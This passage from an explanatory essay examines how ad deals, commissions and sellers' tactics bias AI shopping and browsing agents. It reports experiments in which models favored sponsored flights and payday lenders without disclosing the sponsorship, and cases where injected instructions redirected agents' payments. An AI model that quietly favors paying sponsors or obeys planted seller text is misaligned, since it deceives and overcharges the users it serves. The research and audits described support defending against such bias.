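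Relying on one unpaid developer has its own risks. Mozilla removed uBlock Origin Lite from its store in late 2024 after a disagreement with Hill, and Firefox users who wanted it had to install it by hand. The original uBlock Origin is still in the store, and Firefox still supports it fully. Opera says it will also keep supporting Manifest V2 extensions, while Microsoft plans to finish phasing them out of Edge for consumers by the end of 2026. Brave builds the volunteers' filter lists into the browser, so its ad blocking doesn't depend on an extension. Chrome users who want an ad blocker that has its full abilities and takes no money from advertisers therefore have to switch browsers.

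## Commercial pressure on the makers of browsing agents

A browsing agent costs its maker money every time somebody uses it, unlike an ad blocker. To buy one pack of batteries, an AI model may have to read a dozen pages and screenshots, and the model usually runs on servers the maker pays for. The maker can recover that cost from its users, or from the shops, advertisers and publishers its agent deals with.

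### How makers earn money

Subscriptions give makers the strongest reason to serve the user, and most of the larger makers sell them. But a flat monthly fee also gives a maker a reason to save on computing. An agent that reads only the first page of results costs less to run than one that reads five, and the user probably won't learn what was on the other four.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the test covered logged-in American adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans, while Plus, Pro and business subscribers saw no ads. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, reports that the test reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand after March 26. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) states that within six weeks of the launch, the ads were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

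OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. An academic audit of the first ads found that they appeared below the answer, separate from the model's text. The promise about answers doesn't explicitly cover an agent's actions, such as choosing which pack of batteries to put in the cart. A customer would probably expect it to cover that choice too.

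Other makers had introduced ads earlier. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists ads in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode for search and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Google has been more careful with its Gemini app. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads there. That statement doesn't commit Google to keeping ads out of Gemini.

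Perplexity started experimenting with ads in 2024, but the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company was abandoning them because it feared users would stop trusting its answers.

Anthropic has refused to put advertising in its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that when someone asks for help choosing running shoes or a mortgage, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Anthropic depends mostly on subscriptions and business customers, so the refusal costs it less than it would cost Google. The refusal is a company policy, which Anthropic could change.

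Makers can also charge shops for purchases made through their agents. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said shops would pay a small fee on each completed order and that the fee wouldn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But if several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider, among other things, whether a shop offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI justified this as a convenience for the user, which it may well be, but it also directs orders toward shops that pay OpenAI.

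Deals with publishers create similar pressure. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that shares 80% of its revenue with participating publishers, partly according to how often agents use their articles. The plan gives Perplexity a reason to favor participating publishers over others, because subscribers who never see the participants' articles may cancel. Perplexity has little reason to favor one participant over another, since its own share doesn't depend on which of them an agent picks.

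Lawsuits may also influence an agent. In October 2025 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT Atlas, then OpenAI's browser, to summarize articles from PCMag and The New York Times, whose owners were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Atlas avoided the articles and worked from other sources. For the Times article it used reports from the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Associated Press and Reuters, all of which except Reuters had agreements with OpenAI.

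The researchers tried only a few articles, and OpenAI has since closed Atlas. Legal caution may also explain the result better than commercial preference, since a company accused of copying a newspaper has good reason to avoid copying more of it. Still, the user asked for one article and got a substitute chosen partly to suit OpenAI.

### What a small bias costs

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for headphones, and two equally good pairs cost $40 and $41. The shop selling the second pair pays the agent's maker 8% of the price, or $3.28. Let λ (lambda) be the weight the agent gives to a dollar of the maker's income compared with a dollar of benefit to the user. The agent picks the dearer pair if

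λ × $3.28 > $1

which is true once λ exceeds 1/3.28, or about 0.30. An agent that values the maker's dollar at only a third of the user's will therefore overcharge the user. If both pairs cost $40, any λ above zero is enough to decide the choice. The user then loses nothing on that purchase, but the other seller loses a sale for not paying and may have to start paying, which could raise prices later.

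The same agent would choose the cheaper batteries. If the $9 and $14 packs are equally good and the seller of the $14 pack pays 8%, the maker would earn $1.12 from a choice that costs the user $5, so the agent would choose the $14 pack only if λ were above about 4.5. A mildly biased agent can therefore pass a test where one option is clearly better for the user and still cheat its users when the options are close, which is when they are least likely to notice. Over a million purchases of these headphones, users would pay an extra $1 million and the maker would collect $3.28 million.

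If the maker tests two versions of its agent and keeps the one that earns more without annoying users, it may end up with a positive λ that no employee chose. Google and Amazon also have advertising income to protect, so they could be tempted to favor advertisers even without a commission on the purchase.

### Models told to favor sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company asks them to consider its interests. They told 23 models to act as a booking assistant and suggested, without requiring it, that the models favor flights from airlines that paid the company. The user wanted a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring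 airlines at random each time.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to customers who seemed well-off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for customers who seemed poor.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, but it almost always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

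To see how models weighed the two sides, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the company's commission and fitted a formula to the results:

agent's utility = β × user's utility + γ × company's utility

The ratio of γ to β corresponds roughly to λ in the headphones example. They also estimated a general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the amounts involved, which was moderate to high in almost all models. Most models' recommendations also varied with what the user stood to lose, but less consistently with the size of the commission.

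Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-3.5. For a customer with $5,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 71% of trials, whether the commission was 1% or 20%. For a customer with $500, it did so in 10% to 15% of trials. The headphones example assumes a maker that wants more income, but these models mostly reacted to being told that a sponsor existed. A seller might therefore gain a large advantage from a small payment, if the payment buys only a line in the maker's instructions.

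Telling models to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably work. When Wu and colleagues tried it, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended them more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The researchers don't establish why, but any further mention of whose interests to serve may have drawn attention to the sponsorship.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiments only prove that models follow instructions, which is usually a good thing. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthier traveler might reasonably pay more for a better airline. Both points are fair. The experiments don't show that any company has told its agent to favor sponsors. Randomizing the sponsors makes the airline's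 reputation matter less, but price is still the only real measure of benefit.

The objection is less reassuring for users than for engineers, though. A maker can change its agent's behavior with one sentence that users never see and that the agent's replies often don't mention. Some requests also have no innocent explanation. When Wu and colleagues tested a request for help from a user in financial trouble, GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short loans, in 71% of trials. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials.

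### What the user can say to the agent

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves. They ran the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the two OpenAI models. Without protection, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user's message included a short request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

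The drop is a little less surprising given that the added request tells the model which flight to pick. Another request, to choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship, worked nearly as well without a table. Asking the open-weight models only to act as independent advisers left them at about 20%. Users seem to need to give the model a criterion for choosing, not just ask it to be honest.

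That makes the method more useful for buying batteries than for choosing a good hotel, which can't be judged on price alone. It also requires the user to suspect a problem. Someone who delegates a purchase to save time may not want to write careful instructions and check a table. Maier and colleagues think schools should teach people to ask for such a table, and they expect comparison services to limit how much sellers can overcharge for sponsored products. They accept that neither would help someone who needs money today and is referred to a payday lender.

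### Position, labels and wording

Agents have biases even when nobody instructs them to favor a sponsor. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed products in two rows of four. They had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose products in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. In 500 versions of each page, they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

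All three models favored products in the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it. The estimate was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. Telling a model to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data.

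The models penalized products labeled "Sponsored" and rewarded those the shop had labeled "Overall Pick". The penalty hurts sellers who pay for a label, but perhaps not those who pay for the top row. A shop that sells positions can influence an agent whose maker takes no money from anyone. The penalty also gives sellers and makers a reason to leave the "Sponsored" label off. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found the penalty weakens when the agent's instructions say it works for a booking platform.

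Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They had another AI rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales, without changing the product itself. One rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. This isn't necessarily manipulation, because a clearer description may help a customer.

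Some mistakes had nothing to do with sellers. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. A user who finds a more expensive product in the cart therefore can't tell whether the agent was serving someone else's interests or just made a mistake.

Research from 2026 gives more mixed evidence that an item's position affects whether agents choose it. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared agents in 7,000 shopping sessions with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and position affected their final choice mainly when they used less reasoning effort. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports that, on average, models recommended the hotel in fifth place only 3.7 percentage points less often than the one in first. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, the advantage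 of first place was about 26 points.

Reasoning costs money to run, so a maker that charges a flat subscription has an incentive to limit how much its agent does, which could make the agent easier to sway. This may affect users more than outright sponsorship does, because it can happen without the maker intending it.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the pull of selling cues by the price difference that would have the same effect. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, an authority cue was worth about 20%, or $8 on a $40 pair, while a scarcity cue was worth less than 2%. Across 14,976 trials, the agent chose whichever product came first 56.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without a position bias.

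Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, put advertisements on a hotel-booking site and observed how agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models used it. The agents didn't avoid the ads, but keywords and structured facts such as prices influenced them more than emotional pictures did. An advertiser could respond by writing ads that look to an agent like ordinary product data.

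Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, Magentic Marketplace (2025), in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order meals or hire home repairers. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. If real markets worked this way, businesses would spend their money on faster agents instead of better meals or repairs.

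### Paid results in the tools agents use

Besides reading web pages, agents get information from outside tools, such as a product search or a hotel database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Whoever runs a tool can include paid placements in its results. The agent's maker may earn nothing from these placements and may not know they are there.

In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues searched 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers for such ads and found evidence of them on only 579, or 0.57%. Servers that require a login could carry more, but for now agents rarely encounter ads this way.

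The ads they did find were hard to recognize. Of the 6,499 they collected from 226 servers, only 9.3% had an explicit label such as "sponsored". Nearly two thirds of the links hid where they led, and many earned a referral commission for the tool's operator, as Honey's did for PayPal. Asking to buy something, instead of asking about it in general, produced a substantially different set of ads but didn't make any tool more likely to label them.

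Ad blockers offer little protection here. EasyList, a filter list maintained by volunteers, matched 4.5% of the ad links. Many of the others led to the operator's address or directly to a shop, and a filter that blocked those addresses would also block the results the user wanted.

### How sellers steer agents from outside

A seller can also try to influence the agent without paying its maker or the shop. The simplest way is to write product pages that make models more likely to choose the product, as in the experiment with rewritten descriptions. Sellers have long done something similar for search engines. The most extreme way is prompt injection, which uses text hidden in a review, an image or an advertisement. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which attackers delivered such text to agents through ordinary purchased ads.

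In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, dishonest businesses tried to manipulate agents with invented credentials, claims of popularity and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were very vulnerable to injected instructions, which in some conditions redirected every payment to the dishonest businesses. Makers have since replaced these models, so the results are better evidence of how widely resistance varies than of how any agent on sale in late 2026 would behave.

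Injected text subverts the agent from outside, so that it carries out the seller's wishes while its maker and its user both believe it is working for the user. The maker hasn't betrayed anyone, and a promise to keep advertising out of answers remains literally true. A personal shopper who is deceived by a salesman has been careless at worst, not disloyal like one who takes a bribe, but the customer still pays too much.

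How a maker earns money affects its incentive to protect its agent from manipulation. A maker that loses subscribers when its agent buys bad products has a reason to pay for defenses. One that earns a commission on every purchase has less reason, at least until returns and complaints become expensive.

A shopping agent can steer customers without using false or hidden text. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (September 2026) examines how an agent could serve sellers through the questions it asks. An agent that asks whether headphones should cancel noise, but never asks about budget, will tend to choose expensive ones. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes an assistant that ranks the best product first and still leads the customer to a worse one, because of the alternative displayed beside it. This distortion disappears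 when the agent makes the purchase itself, since the customer no longer compares the two, but the customer also loses the chance to notice if the ranking was wrong.

### Disclosure

The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to disclose advertising clearly and conspicuously, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to show that something is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that these rules assume a person sees the label. When an agent reads the ad, the label is just more text to the model, which may leave it out of its answer.

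The proposed remedy is to attach a disclosure to each item in a tool's results, in a fixed format that includes the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The agent's software could then show it to the user regardless of what the model wrote. This would work well for honest operators, but it would catch those that now hide their commissions only if somebody compared their declarations with their links.

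Studies suggest that labeling ads may do little to protect people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) draws on experiments in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose a book using a search engine or an AI assistant. When the assistant tried to persuade them, about 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those using ordinary search results. Most didn't notice the persuasion, and adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that put personalized ads in its answers. Many users didn't recognize the ads even when the chatbot disclosed them.

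Sponsorship labels may be more useful to an agent than to its user, because agents tend to rate sponsored products lower. An agent that reliably received accurate labels could give paid claims less weight on its user's behalf, but this helps only if the agent's own maker isn't the one being paid.

Regulators have started to address agents directly. In guidance from March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, just as they are for what their employees do. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaches. The guidance is mostly about agents that businesses use to deal with customers, so it fits a shop's AI sales assistant better than a browsing agent. In the United States, Senator Warner's bill would cover agents that act for users, but Congress hasn't passed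 it.

### Outside audits

The experiments on flights and headphones show that outsiders can measure an agent's loyalty without access to its code. An auditor could also estimate λ. If an agent picks $40.50 headphones that pay its maker an 8% commission over a $40 pair that pays none, but switches to the cheaper pair when the price gap is any larger, then it treats $3.24 for the maker as worth about 50 cents to the user. λ is therefore about 0.15 (0.50 ÷ 3.24).

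Real audits would be messier. An auditor would need to know which sellers pay the maker and how much, which makers don't generally publish. Models also have preferences that nobody paid for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models favor certain named sources, sometimes regardless of what those sources have written, and keep doing so when told not to. An agent that often recommends a maker's partner might have done the same before the partnership, so the auditor would also need results from before the deal.

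Results can also become outdated quickly when a model is updated. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The scoring method can matter almost as much as the model. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same replies, and the share judged to recommend the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the judge.

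A maker could also recognize auditors, as Honey allegedly recognized likely testers. Audits would therefore work better if auditors used ordinary accounts, made real purchases, repeated the tests after every major update and could check the maker's standing instructions and contracts. Nobody has published such an audit of a browsing agent, but the work on ChatGPT's ads suggests that researchers can check at least some of a maker's public promises.

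### Switching to another agent

If users can leave easily, a maker that takes money to favor other parties over them risks losing them. Agents are probably easier to replace than browsers, since a person can install a second extension in a minute and give it the same task. The choice of agent can also change which product gets picked. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time.

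But those differences don't tell the customer which agent was right, and nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of customers switching makes agents more loyal. The history of ad blockers suggests that this threat works for harms people can see. A customer who paid $1 too much for headphones wouldn't know to complain, because they never saw the better offer. Asking a second agent to check the first would help with expensive purchases, unless the same sellers were paying both makers.

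Switching agents could also get harder. An agent that has learned a family's sizes, allergies and favorite brands does a better job than a new one, and its maker may not let users take that information with them. W3C's requirement that a loyal user agent help people leave would matter more for agents than it does for browsers, because browser users mainly have bookmarks and passwords to move.

### Models on the user's own device

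An agent that runs entirely on the user's laptop costs its maker little once installed, so the maker is under less pressure to find other income. The user, or a programmer the user trusts, can also read the agent's standing instructions and stop the maker from changing them remotely. Screenshots of the user's shopping can stay on the device.

A model that runs on the user's own computer can still favor sponsors, however. The open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested include several small enough for a good laptop. When the instructions favored sponsors, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the expensive flight in 81% of trials, more than either OpenAI model, while Phi-4-mini did so in 17%. Whose interests a model serves depends on who writes its instructions, so a browser company that installed a local model and kept control of its instructions could take money from sellers as easily as before.

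Small models may also be worse at the job. *A Cue's Hidden Price* had to leave Llama-3.1-8B out of its comparison because position drove the model's choices. In Microsoft's marketplace, the two smaller open-weight models were swayed by both injected instructions and ordinary sales psychology. A user might therefore have to choose between a capable agent whose maker has mixed motives and a local one that is easier for sellers to fool. Better small models would ease that choice, and they have been improving quickly, but their developers will still need a source of income.
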